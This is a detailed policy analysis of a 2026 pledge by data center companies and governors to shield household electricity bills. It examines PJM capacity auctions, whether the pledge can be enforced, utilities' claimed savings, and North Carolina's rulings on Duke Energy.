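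A more serious objection is that plant owners would have behaved differently without data centers. Prices would have stayed lower for a while, some owners might have closed old plants, and prices would then have risen anyway. PJM simulated the July 2026 auction without a price cap and similarly warns that it doesn't know how offers might have changed. The monitor's method is therefore more reliable for a single auction than for a decade of auctions.

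Others blame PJM's rules. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Ontiveros (2026), whose firm sells a competing model, estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Both their estimate and the monitor's could be right. When supply is tight, removing any one of several causes can reduce the price sharply, so each can seem responsible for most of the increase, and the two estimates should not be added together.

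PJM (2024) also disputed the monitor's hypothetical auctions, arguing that the July 2024 price would have reached the maximum across the whole region if PJM had adopted other changes the monitor recommended. That dispute was about market rules, not the later data center estimates, but it shows how much a hypothetical auction's result depends on what the analyst changes.

Good evidence supports the conclusion that data centers have raised PJM's capacity prices, though their exact share of the increases is uncertain. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that the increases are almost entirely due to data centers.

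### The January 2026 agreement

In January 2026, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of PJM's states agreed on a plan for the auctions. EPA describes three parts: more than $15 billion of new power plants, a cap on what existing plants can earn, and a requirement that data centers pay for the plants built for them whether or not they use the power. The last part closely resembles the pledge made two months later.

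The agreement could not change the auctions by itself, because PJM had to propose new rules and FERC had to approve them. The two main proposals had very different results.

PJM had already agreed with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, to set a temporary price cap and floor for the July and December 2025 auctions. PJM's market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in those auctions. In April 2026, FERC extended the limits to two more auctions, according to Clean Power Press.

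PJM estimates that without the cap, the July 2026 price would have been about $555 per megawatt-day in most of the region, and the auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The saving didn't depend on voluntary action, because PJM couldn't pay plants more than the cap. The cap also shows that governors can have more influence over PJM than the *Inquirer* suggests, at least when they act together and FERC agrees.

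In the monitor's table, the estimated cost of data centers falls with each auction, but this overstates the improvement because the cap kept the last three prices from fully reflecting the shortage. In July 2026, PJM ended up 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement, which raises the risk of outages.

Critics say the cap discourages new plants. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be financially viable. In PJM's simulation, removing the cap added only 77 megawatts, but the simulation used existing offers, so it left out any plants that a higher price might have attracted. The cap probably did little harm to supply in that auction, but it could do much more if investors expect it to last.

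The shortage also limits how much a company that signs the pledge can lower household bills. Adding 500 megawatts of new supply makes the grid more reliable, but the auction price could stay at the cap until other companies close much of the remaining gap.

The plan for new power plants has gone less smoothly. The White House and the governors had asked for an emergency auction with 15-year commitments, according to Particle News. PJM's board told its staff to develop one, and on July 31 PJM asked FERC to approve a one-time "backstop" purchase. Data centers and other large customers could first sign private contracts with new suppliers, and PJM would then buy whatever supply was still needed, according to Electron Economics.

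PJM did not promise that data centers would pay for everything it bought. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports PJM's view that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. Households would therefore still depend on their state's tariffs for protection.

FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. PJM had intended to start accepting offers on September 30 but postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The following week, the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need, a measure the administration had announced in January but was still seeking (*Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026).

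In November, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, down from 6,800 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If the original amount would have cost $15 billion, 630 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion at the same rate. Private contracts could add more, but the promised building program now looks much smaller.

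Buying less is sensible if the data centers aren't coming, but PJM used the earlier, higher forecasts in its July auction, and that auction's price still applies. In mid-November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

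### A separate auction

Bowring says the pledge cannot be kept under PJM's current rules and the only solution is a separate auction for data centers. He would first have data centers contract for their own generation. PJM would then hold auctions for those that couldn't, and buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts.

In the example, if new plants cost $600 per megawatt-day, the data centers would pay about $1.1 billion a year for their 5,000 megawatts, twice their bill in the shared auction. Other customers would keep paying $100 per megawatt-day and avoid a $6.9 billion increase, because the higher price would apply only to the new demand.

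An individual company can keep its promise under the existing rules if it has a new plant ready in the same year as its data center, so "impossible" is too strong in that case. Bowring's criticism is more convincing for the signers as a group, because the July 2026 auction attracted so little new supply.

A separate auction wouldn't solve the timing problem unless data centers waited for their power plants to be built or accepted power cuts during shortages, as under the PJM plan that FERC mostly rejected in October. Separating only new data centers would also leave existing ones affecting prices in the main auction, as the monitor acknowledged in a report summarized by the American Public Power Association.

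### Regions without these auctions

In the Southeast and much of the West, utilities own most of their power plants or buy power under long contracts, and state commissions decide what customers pay. A new data center there can require an expensive plant, but it doesn't raise the payment to every existing plant.

Suppose the utilities in the example owned all the plants, the old ones cost $100 per megawatt-day, and the new ones cost $600. The average cost would rise to $125, and existing customers would pay about $0.9 billion more a year instead of $6.9 billion. A commission could avoid most of that increase by charging the data centers for the new plants.

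If a data center closes early, customers in these states may have to keep paying for a plant they don't need. In an auction region, the plant's owner generally bears more of that loss. The dispute over Entergy's gas plant and Meta's data center in Louisiana is about this kind of cost.

Some utilities in PJM supply their own capacity outside the auction, which partly protects their customers from its price. Texas has no capacity auction, but its wholesale electricity prices rise when power is short, so data centers can still raise costs for other customers there.

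The governors who signed the pledge therefore have very different amounts of control over how data centers affect power prices. Louisiana's commission can reject a plant it thinks would serve Meta at other customers' expense. Ohio's governor signed too, but the capacity price there depends partly on data centers in Virginia.

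## Whether the pledge binds the companies and governors that signed it

Signers control some of the costs in the pledge. Google can agree to pay for a substation that it stops using, and Duke Energy can ask its state commissions to require such payments. The pledge almost certainly doesn't oblige either company to do so. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff write in *The Future of Data Center Power* (National Law Review, 2026) that the pledge is not legally binding and gives private parties no right to sue.

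Those conclusions apply to the pledge on its own. A signature can still matter in a dispute under another law, and how much depends on what the signers promised.

### Proclamation 11014

On March 4, the day the technology companies signed the pledge, Trump issued Proclamation 11014, which describes a stronger promise than the one in the pledge. According to the proclamation, the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". The pledge never uses the word "guarantee". In it, the companies "agree to protect American consumers from price hikes", which leaves more room for argument. A president can't enlarge a company's promise by describing it in stronger words, so a court would start with the text the companies accepted.

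After this introduction, the proclamation declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and that seven companies accepted the terms that day. Neither declaration requires a company, a federal agency or a state to do anything. No agency has to collect figures, publish a report or check whether a signer has paid, and the proclamation sets no penalty. A president usually needs a specific legal power to give orders to a private company, but the proclamation cites the Constitution and laws only in general and names no particular statute.

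The ArentFox Schiff lawyers expect regulators, parties to rate cases and opponents of new data centers to quote the "national policy" phrase. A commission might find it persuasive, but it gives the White House no power over retail rates.

### Gaps in the wording

Companies promise to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rate structures and to pay "these rates" whether or not they use the power. The promise to pay therefore depends on the negotiation, and if the talks fail, there are no separate rates to pay. A company that asks for and gets a 30% minimum charge keeps its promise by paying it, although other customers could be left with most of the cost of an empty data center.

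The phrase "price hikes" has no baseline. Suppose a household's rate would have fallen from 16 cents to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a new data center keeps it at 16. The rate is no higher than last year, but a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $108 more a year than it would have without the data center. Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* reports a related ambiguity that Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins pointed out. The pledge might be meant to put customers back where they would have been without the data center boom, or it might exempt every data center that already exists.

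"Full cost" is just as uncertain. In the earlier example, a data center added $400 million a year to a utility's costs but paid only $233 million at the average rate. Its owner could say that it had paid the full approved price of its service, and customers could answer that it still owed $167 million. The customers have the better reading, because the pledge refers to the full cost of the resources the company needs. The next commitment helps them less, because it covers "adequate network upgrade costs" without saying who decides what is adequate. The White House web page for the pledge omits "adequate", so two official versions of the commitment differ on a point that could be worth millions of dollars.

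The promise to "build, bring, or buy" power has a similar problem. *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that restarted nuclear plants, new gas plants and existing contracts with plants under construction might all qualify. State law can also keep a company from fulfilling the promise. R Street Institute's *State utility laws are the primary barrier to Trump's AI ratepayer protection* argues that the best way to use this commitment is to let business customers choose their electricity supplier. Where a state gives the local utility a monopoly, a data center that failed to buy its own supply could truthfully blame the law.

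The companies decide for themselves when it is "possible" to add capacity for the public or to lend their backup generators to the grid.

One phrase in the pledge favors customers. Companies agree to protect consumers from price hikes "including by" taking the five steps, which suggests that the steps are examples of a broader promise. On that reading, a company that pays for its own plants and lines but still pushes up the regional capacity price hasn't fully kept its promise. A lawyer for customers would certainly make this argument, but the pledge provides no forum to hear it.

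The pledge does not list the costs it covers or set rules for tracking them. Regulators have been more precise about other promises to protect ratepayers. When utilities merge, they sometimes promise to hold customers harmless from the costs of the deal. FERC's *Final Policy Statement in PL15-3* lists the kinds of cost that such a promise should cover and gives guidance on controls and procedures for tracking them.

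### Could anyone enforce it?

Nobody seems to have sued over the pledge so far, so the law firms' analyses are predictions.

A contract normally needs two parties, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and an exchange in which each side gives something for what it gets. The pledge doesn't name another party. The obvious candidate is the federal government, which arguably offered something in return. Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid’s hardest problems* (2026), an interview with Ari Peskoe of Harvard, notes that Trump promised to push for faster permits for related energy projects. But the pledge doesn't mention permits or make either side's promise depend on the other's. A judge would also have to decide what "full cost" meant before ordering anyone to pay it. A contract claim therefore looks weak, and the government would have to choose to bring it.

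Courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost money. Households would have a weak case under this rule, because most of them would have bought electricity from the same utility without the pledge. A town that gave a data center a tax break because of the pledge would have a better case, but it would still have to prove that it relied on the pledge and not on the expected jobs and tax revenue. A careful town would also have written the promise into its own agreement.

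Customers could also claim that the companies and the government made a contract for customers' benefit. The pledge's wording supports this a little, since it names American consumers as the people it protects. But the claim fails if there is no contract, and courts are reluctant to let members of the public sue over a government contract that doesn't say they may. A customer who wanted money back would also be asking the court to decide that an approved rate was too high, a question courts generally leave to the commission.

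Laws against deceptive statements are more promising because they don't require a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (1999) confirms that the agency's authority covers the electric power industry. The FTC's 1983 policy on deception, which the advertisers' association ANA (2024) reprints, applies to statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices.

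To show that a broken promise was deceptive, the FTC would normally need evidence that the company never meant to keep it or had no basis for making it. The FTC would also have to show that the promise could affect what consumers do, which is difficult when most households can't choose their utility. A false claim about the present would be easier to challenge. If a utility told its customers that data centers already paid all their costs, but its own cost-of-service study showed that they didn't, investigators could compare the claim with the study.

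Winning such a case would probably stop the claim without changing anyone's rates. The FTC, whose members the president appoints, also seems unlikely to pursue companies for a promise he is promoting. Critics of utilities have petitioned the agency before, but over a different complaint. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Petition for FTC Investigation into the Electric Utility Industry’s Abusive Practices* (2022), 239 groups and companies asked it to investigate practices that they said stifled competition from renewable energy.

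State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer protection laws, and many states also let consumers sue. But some of these laws exempt conduct that a utility commission regulates. After Duke Energy signed the pledge, North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, asked the company to repeat its promise to the state's utility commission "in writing, where it can be enforced" (McLaughlin 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*). His wording suggests he doesn't think he could enforce the promise as it stands.

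Investors have a separate remedy if a publicly traded company misleads them. Perkins Coie regards the added costs and take-or-pay obligations as material items for disclosure, so a company may have to tell investors how much it has agreed to pay. Shareholders or federal securities regulators could bring a case if it lied about that. But securities law protects investors, who would have little reason to sue a company that saved them money by quietly paying less than it had promised, unless the discovery hurt the share price. Households might benefit more from the disclosures themselves, which could reveal commitments that utility contracts keep secret.

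The administration could also plausibly punish a company without going to court, by giving its projects less help. Perkins Coie says the main ways to enforce the pledge are reputational and political. But the pledge doesn't make any permit conditional on compliance, and an agency that refused a permit because a company broke a voluntary promise would invite a lawsuit. The administration also wants more data centers. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) cites Trump's July 2025 executive order to speed up data center permits. Latitude Media noted that Trump didn't say at the March signing how he would hold the companies accountable.

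A signature's most practical legal use is probably as evidence in a rate case. The ArentFox Schiff lawyers think that parties may cite the pledge to show which principles for dividing costs the industry accepts. A consumer advocate could ask a company's witness, under oath, why the company promised in Washington to pay the full cost of its power and then asked the commission for a 60% minimum charge. The witness could reasonably reply that the pledge left the details to negotiation, but the commission could still weigh the exchange with the rest of the evidence.

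### Why signing cannot bind a commission

A governor can't sign the pledge on behalf of a utility commission, which has to decide rates on the evidence before it. In its statement on the March pledge, NARUC welcomed the White House's recognition that states and their commissions are responsible for rate designs and contract terms. Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Intelligence, told Latitude Media that commissions could put the pledge's terms into tariffs but "nothing in the pledge requires them to." He also said that FERC has no authority to enforce the commitments.

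Even a state legislature can't give away all of its future power over rates. Kansas passed a law promising not to reduce or impair certain charges on utility bills, because those charges repay investors who bought bonds. A legal opinion that CapEdge published treats this as a strong commitment, but says a contract isn't enforceable if it bargains away the state's reserved powers, the basic powers a government has to keep. Kansas made its promise in a statute, about a defined charge, to investors who had paid for it, while the governors who signed the pledge had only a one-sentence addendum.

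Courts order an official to act only when the law imposes a clear duty, and a promise to do what is possible in one's position doesn't create such a duty. The governors don't seem to disagree, and the Office of the Governor of Idaho's *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (2026) calls the pledge voluntary. A governor's signature also doesn't commit the next governor, and two signers, Brian Kemp of Georgia and Mike DeWine of Ohio, leave office in January 2027 because of term limits.

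A utility can promise more than a governor can. It can't promise a particular retail rate either, because its commission has to approve the rate, but it controls what it asks for. Peskoe says utilities "hold the pen", since they write the terms of service and data centers are only customers. A useful pledge for utilities would therefore cover their filings. For example, Duke could promise to propose a minimum charge of 100%, or never to ask households to pay for a line it built for a data center. The commission could reject the minimum charge, but Duke could keep the second promise on its own.

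### The same promise in three forms

The commitment to pay for unused power is the easiest to make binding, and Peskoe calls it perhaps the most doable part of the pledge. Suppose a data center reserves 500 megawatts, uses only 200, and is charged $10,000 a month for each megawatt. It owes $2 million a month if it pays only for what it uses, and $4.25 million if it must pay for at least 85% of what it reserved. The difference is $27 million a year, and whether the utility can collect it depends on where the company made its promise.

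| | Pledge | Signed service contract | Approved tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the data center owes | Payment for unused power, with no amount or length of time | Whatever minimum the contract sets | The published minimum, on the same terms for every customer it covers |
| Who can sue or complain | Nobody has a clear right to | The utility | The utility, or a customer who thinks the utility isn't applying the tariff; the commission can also act |
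| Where | In public, or as evidence in another case | In court or arbitration, or at the commission if state law allows | Usually at the commission, then in court |
| Likely remedy | Bad publicity | The unpaid money, collateral or an exit fee | The same, plus an order to the utility to bill correctly |

A household generally can't sue the data center in any of these cases. With a tariff, its complaint would be against the utility for failing to charge the data center properly. With a contract, it depends on the utility to collect the money, and the utility may be lenient if it hopes to sell the same company more power. If it is, the commission can set rates in the next rate case as though the utility had collected the $27 million, so that shareholders bear the loss.

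Google and Indiana Michigan Power have both signed the pledge, and a contract between them shows how much more detail a binding promise needs. The utility asked the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission to approve the contract in July 2025, before the pledge existed. Under the contract, Google would provide capacity from power plants and use less electricity itself at certain times. In the commission's *In the Matter of the Petition of Indiana Michigan Power Company* (2026), the utility's witness testified that Google was responsible for delays, shortfalls and penalties, and had to provide security. State law requires the commission to review such contracts, and this one could take effect only with its approval. Google would keep paying its regular charges under an existing tariff.

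Google made the contract through a special purpose entity, a separate company set up for a particular transaction. The company that owes the money may therefore not be on the White House's list. If that company has few assets of its own, its collateral matters far more than Google's reputation.

The public also had trouble seeing what Google had agreed to. An expert for the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, complained that the utility had blacked out the size of the data center's demand, the length of the contract and the calculation of Google's bill credits, though the utility disclosed more in a later version. The expert also thought the penalty for failing to cut power use was modest compared with what a failure could cost the utility in PJM's market. A weak penalty can make the utility's right to sue under the contract worth little. Even so, the coalition and the state's consumer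 advocate both recommended approving the contract with conditions.

Wisconsin groups objected more strongly to a contract that Alliant Energy, another signer, proposed for a data center in Beaver Dam. They argued in WisPolitics that the commission should reject the contract and require a tariff, which they consider a stronger protection for customers. The public couldn't see the data center's demand, the length of the contract or how Alliant would calculate the payment for ending it early, so outsiders couldn't work out who would pay if the data center closed.

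A tariff can also prevent disputes by discouraging companies that aren't serious. Peskoe notes that AEP Ohio's projected data center demand fell from roughly 30,000 megawatts to around 13,000 after regulators approved its tariff. He presumes some speculative projects dropped out rather than sign firm contracts. Others may have moved to states with easier terms, which would help customers in Ohio more than customers nationwide. Industrial customers in Ohio claim the lower forecast is still too high.

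A later commission can loosen a tariff's terms, but only in a proceeding where consumer advocates can object, whereas a company can reinterpret the pledge without telling anyone.

### The case for a promise nobody can enforce

Supporters of the pledge can accept all this and still think it worthwhile. Data center companies will need approvals from towns, utilities and commissions for years, and a reputation for breaking promises would make those approvals harder to get. At the March signing, Trump said the technology companies "need some PR help". Regulators can also copy the pledge's terms into tariffs and contracts. Perkins Coie expects the pledge to become a benchmark even for companies that didn't sign.

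Regulatory Assistance Project's *Ratepayer protection reality part 1* calls the pledge a "constructive signpost" for people negotiating over data center costs, but acknowledges that it doesn't directly change state or federal policy. The energy expert in Cato Institute's *Data-Center Ratepayer Measures Lack Enforcement, Cato Energy Expert Says* (2026) welcomes the attention to cost shifts but doubts that the pledge alone will change what utilities or regulators do. The two views are fairly close, since the pledge is useful only if negotiators follow it.

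## Whether voluntary promises have changed what customers pay

On the day of the July expansion, the White House said the pledge was "already delivering real relief" and gave seven examples. Latitude Media found that the deals with announced savings all predated the pledge, so they aren't evidence that it works. If the figures are accurate, the deals can still show how much a good agreement between a utility and a data center saves other customers.

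### The White House's list of savings

The table combines the White House's list with the utilities' own forecasts, where those are more specific.

| State and utility | Claimed benefit to customers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, DTE Energy | $1.7 billion over 20 years from a contract with Google | $85 million |
| Indiana, NiSource | At least $1.4 billion over 15 years from Amazon and Google's parent company | $93 million |
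| Georgia, Georgia Power | $102 a year for a typical household, starting in 2029 | Not given as a total |
| Mississippi, Entergy | About $2 billion from a contract with Amazon | No period given |
| Louisiana, Entergy | Nearly $3 billion over 20 years from contracts with Meta | About $150 million |

The White House doesn't give a baseline for any of its figures or say whether a state commission checked them. The estimates seem to come from the utilities, which have an interest in making the deals look good. *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers*, a statement from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, repeats several of them as the companies' own expectations. It also reports Entergy's estimate that data centers will save its 2.3 million customers in three states $7 billion. That is about $3,000 per customer, but the association doesn't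 say over how many years, or how the savings would be split between households and factories.

DTE asked Michigan's commission for another $500 million in a 2026 rate request. Utilities usually state such requests as extra revenue per year, and the average yearly saving DTE forecasts from the Google contract is about a sixth of that amount. DTE also promised not to seek another increase until at least 2028, but only if both Google and Oracle get their data centers running. The promise has some value to customers, although it doesn't affect the increase DTE has already requested.

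Savings spread over 20 years are also worth less today than their total. At a 7% discount rate, savings of $85 million a year for DTE's customers would be worth about $900 million today, assuming DTE has not already discounted its figures.

Sources disagree about the dates of Georgia Power's rate freeze and reduction. According to the White House, the utility's parent company is freezing base rates through 2029 and saving a typical household over $100 a year. Latitude Media reports that Georgia Power froze its rates in July 2025 through 2028, and that a $102 reduction is due in 2029. Latitude's version is more plausible because it explains how the company could promise both a freeze and a cut. The White House seems to have combined the two and described a future saving as a current one. Georgia's regulators also approved a separate plan to lower rates by about $50 a year, according to the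 Edison Electric Institute.

Georgia Power attributes the freeze to revenue from data centers and manufacturers, which is believable. But the freeze keeps in place the six rate increases the company made between 2022 and early 2025 to pay for grid upgrades, new nuclear reactors and expensive fuel.

The White House also credits data centers with supporting a five-year rate freeze by Alliant Energy in Wisconsin. But the Edison Electric Institute says regulators approved the freeze for Alliant's residential customers in Iowa, and links it to projects such as a data center in Cedar Rapids. The institute is probably right about the state, because it represents Alliant and describes the decision in more detail.

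For Louisiana, the White House claims only that Meta will pay all the costs of connecting its data center. Connection is a small part of what the pledge covers, since most of the cost of serving a site that large comes from power plants. Entergy claims much more, estimating a saving of $3 billion. If the state commission's consultant is right that the Texas gas plant would mainly serve Meta, the plant's cost could offset part of that saving.

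Mississippi's $2 billion figure may be the hardest to check, because the state's commission can't review such contracts and outside experts don't get their usual chance to question it under oath.

The Texas example has no savings figure. Crusoe, a data center developer, is powering its Abilene campus with its own gas generation and batteries. If the campus never draws on the grid, it adds little to other customers' bills, but it doesn't help pay for the existing grid either.

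### How a real saving and a rising bill can coexist

Suppose a household pays $150 a month for electricity. Over three years, storm repairs, new local wires and more expensive fuel add $15 to the monthly bill. A new data center pays the utility more than it costs to serve, which takes $5 off the bill. The household now pays $160 instead of $165, so the utility can truthfully announce a $5 saving even though the bill has risen by $10.

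Utilities advertised billions of dollars in savings in the same year that they asked for $18.6 billion in rate increases. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that he often sees utilities claim savings from data centers and then file for large increases. He called the issue "complicated" but said the rhetoric doesn't always match reality.

The size of a saving also depends on what the utility assumes would have happened otherwise. Suppose a utility builds a plant for a data center at a cost of $100 million a year, and the data center pays $120 million. Other customers save $20 million compared with having neither the plant nor the data center. But if the utility assumes that it would have built the plant anyway, it can report a saving of $120 million. That assumption might be reasonable for a utility whose old plants are about to close, but it would be very misleading for one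 that is building only because data centers have asked for power.

The Edison Electric Institute cites recent reports from Columbia University, Brattle and EPRI, an industry research institute, which conclude that data centers put "downward pressure" on rates. This effect corresponds to the $5 in the example and is consistent with the Berkeley research on states where electricity use grew. It doesn't support Trump's prediction that bills will fall, which would require the data center's contribution to exceed the $15.

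Some of the savings on the White House's list are probably real, but they come from contracts and regulators' decisions that already existed. They may appear on a customer's bill only as a smaller increase.

### Duke Energy signs in North Carolina

North Carolina is a better test because its largest utility, Duke Energy, signed the pledge during two rate cases. Duke serves the state through Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress. Duke Energy Carolinas applied for higher rates on November 20, 2025. It first asked for about 18% more from households, then lowered the request to about 11.6%.

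On July 17, 2026, Duke filed a settlement with several parties, including the Public Staff, the state agency that represents customers before the commission, according to a securities filing (Duke Energy, 2026). Under the settlement, households would pay about 9.5% more over two years. It also required Duke to take part in a fast-track process to write new rates for data centers.

Duke signed the pledge six days later. McLaughlin reported that the same day, Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson, both Democrats, called for a tariff that would make the promise binding. "A promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," Jackson said. He had refused to join the settlement because he thought the increase was still too high. He was also fighting Duke Energy Progress's request for about 15% more from households, which he said included nearly $960 million in unnecessary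 costs over two years.

Duke said the pledge matched its existing approach. It announced a framework under which data centers would make long-term commitments, pay to connect, and provide financial protection in case they canceled or shrank their projects. A spokesman said large customers "must pay the costs required to serve them". But by then Duke had already agreed to the increase for households and to the process for writing data center rates, so signing the pledge can't have caused either one.

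Duke and Jackson also disagreed about the size of the increase. Duke described the settlement as an average of 3.7% a year. In August, Jackson accused the company of misrepresenting under oath what households would pay, according to ABC11's *NC attorney general challenges Duke Energy rate hike figure* (2026). Duke's figure is a yearly average for all customers, including factories, while Jackson's covers households over two years and works out at about 4.7% a year. Jackson's figure is more useful to households, and it shows that their rates would rise faster than the average for all customers.

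### A commission uses the pledge against a signer

On September 18, the North Carolina Utilities Commission refused to let Duke build a 250-megawatt gas plant in Richmond County that would have run mainly when demand was high. The plant's estimated cost was $584 million (Wagner, 2026, *In rare step, NC Utilities Commission denies Duke Energy permission*).

The commission's three Republican members wrote that Duke had failed to explain how it would "adhere to its commitments under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge". If Duke applies again, they said, it must propose a way to recover the cost that complies with the pledge. Skibell (2026) reported in Politico's *Citing Trump, GOP regulators reject gas plant for Amazon data center* that the plant would mainly serve a $10 billion Amazon campus.

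The Duke proceeding is the best evidence so far that signing the pledge can have consequences. The pledge gave the commissioners a standard that Duke had publicly accepted, and Duke could lose a profitable investment if it couldn't show how it would meet that standard. With a 7% return and a 40-year life, a $584 million plant would add about $55 million to Duke's revenue requirement in its first year, before taxes, fuel and upkeep. Under the usual averaging, households would pay part of that.

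*North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Duke hadn't shown how much of the plant was for data centers. The company said the plant was part of the cheapest way to serve growing demand across the state. Both Amazon and new homes might need it, and a utility that treats all its plants as one shared fleet has no obvious reason to separate the two. The commission gave Duke a reason to separate them when it cited the pledge.

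It is less certain that the pledge decided the case, because the commissioners had several other objections. They didn't want to approve a new gas plant before they finished reviewing Duke's long-range plan, and they thought Duke had failed to consider reasonable alternatives. Donald van der Vaart said the company hadn't checked whether batteries would be cheaper. Tommy Tucker wanted more evidence that customers wouldn't pay for a plant nobody needed. These are ordinary grounds for refusing a plant, and they might have been enough without the pledge.

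The refusal was still very unusual, as commission staff could remember only one other rejection of a Duke gas project in 35 years. In October 2025, before the pledge, the commission approved Duke's second new gas plant on Hyco Lake. The Sierra Club's *N.C. Regulators Approve Duke’s Second New Gas Plant on Hyco Lake* (2025) complained that customers would pay for that plant while large users such as data centers took most of the power. The contrast between the two decisions is suggestive, but the plants differed in cost and purpose, and the club opposed the Hyco Lake project.

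Floyd McKissick, a Democratic commissioner, dissented on procedural grounds, objecting that his colleagues had based the decision on who would pay. His objection has some merit, because commissions usually settle that question in a rate case, after they have decided whether a plant is needed. But once a plant is built, someone has to pay for it, and a commission has much more bargaining power over a utility that is still waiting for permission.

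Duke can apply again, so the refusal may only have delayed the cost to customers. On November 16, the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) approved a long-range plan under which Duke will pursue about 1,111 megawatts of additional gas turbines between 2030 and 2033, more than four times the capacity of the plant the commission had refused. The plan also includes about 2,730 megawatts of larger and more efficient gas plants. The commission will probably have to decide many more times who pays.

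### What the commission decided in November

In October, Duke Energy reached an agreement with data center operators on a large-load tariff, though environmental groups thought it fell short on some key points (Turner, 2026, *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff*). North Carolina Attorney General Jackson was much more enthusiastic, calling the tariff a "massive step forward" (Turner, 2026, *NC Attorney General Jackson calls Duke Energy's data center tariff*).

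FERC separately approved new transmission rules for Duke Energy Carolinas' large customers. Commissioner David Rosner called the rules' protections "meaningful, if imperfect" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

The state commission issued its rate orders on November 16. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) gives Duke's estimates for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month:

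| Utility | Monthly increase in 2027 | Further monthly increase in 2028 | Extra cost per year by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy Carolinas | $6.53 | $4.66 | $134 |
| Duke Energy Progress | $9.62 | $5.89 | $186 |

Focal News' *Duke Energy Rate Hike Approved by NC Utilities Commission* (2026) reports that residential rates will rise by an average of 4.7% a year. Duke Energy Carolinas had agreed to almost exactly that increase in July, before it signed the pledge. Four months of public pressure, a White House event and a new data center tariff do not seem to have changed the increase for its households.

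WSOC TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy’s rate increase on residential customers* (2026) gives a more favorable account, reporting that the increase is half of what Duke originally requested and that regulators hope the new rules will make data centers cover a big part of rising costs. That hope is reasonable, but the headline overstates data centers' role in easing the increase, because Duke Energy Carolinas had accepted the smaller increase in July, almost three months before it reached an agreement on the tariff.

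The tariff will matter more in later rate cases. It covers data centers above 50 megawatts, and those above 100 megawatts must sign contracts of at least 15 years. The minimum charge is 75% of reserved demand. Data centers must also help pay for facilities built specifically for them and provide letters of credit for transmission upgrades.

The commission thus turned the pledge's promise to pay for unused power into an enforceable rule. It made less progress on the promises to pay the full cost of new power plants and lines. It has not yet decided how to assign some transmission costs or how to calculate a charge for power plants that a departing data center leaves behind. Those decisions could involve a lot of money, because by November 5 Duke had signed agreements for 7,800 megawatts with large customers, including some manufacturers.

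In *Duke Energy's N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase*, a press release from groups that opposed the increases, Rawe welcomed the tariff but objected that it covers only some large customers and leaves the hardest questions to further talks. One of the groups also wanted an optional tariff that would let data centers fund their own clean power, but the commission didn't include one. Such a tariff would have given companies in North Carolina an approved way to "build, bring, or buy" new supply, as the pledge asks.

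The groups also object to parts of customers' bills that the pledge doesn't address. The commission allowed Duke's shareholders a return of 9.8%, and the groups say their proposal of 9.1% could have saved customers as much as $280 million. They also warn that bills for 87,000 customers could rise by $52 in January if Duke's Customer Assistance Program ends. Extending the program would help those households far more than any of the data center terms.

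It is hard to say how much the pledge sped up the tariff, because the state was already moving toward one. The Public Staff had already recommended a dedicated data center tariff in the Duke Energy Progress case, according to S&P Global, and the July settlement had set up the fast-track process. Stein was also making a broader argument that had little to do with the pledge. *Duke Energy Reduces Rate Request*, from the state conservation group NCLCV, quotes him saying of the companies, "They can pay more to lower everyone else's rates." The pledge probably made it more awkward for Duke to resist the tariff.

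### When signers resist binding rules

Data center companies have accepted some binding terms and fought others. In North Carolina, operators agreed to a tariff with Duke. In California, technology companies that signed the pledge opposed a bill that would have held them to it, according to Matthew Freedman of the Utility Reform Network. Klaus and MacCarthy note that an earlier California law on data center costs, from 2025, told the utility commission to assess whether those costs were shifting to other customers but added no protections against it.

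The companies' arguments in earlier cases explain some of the resistance. They complained of discrimination in Ohio, and Amazon objected in Indiana to carrying the risk of new power plants while the utility kept the profit. Amazon's objection is stronger, because a company that guarantees most of a plant's cost takes on much of the risk of owning it, but the utility's shareholders earn the return.

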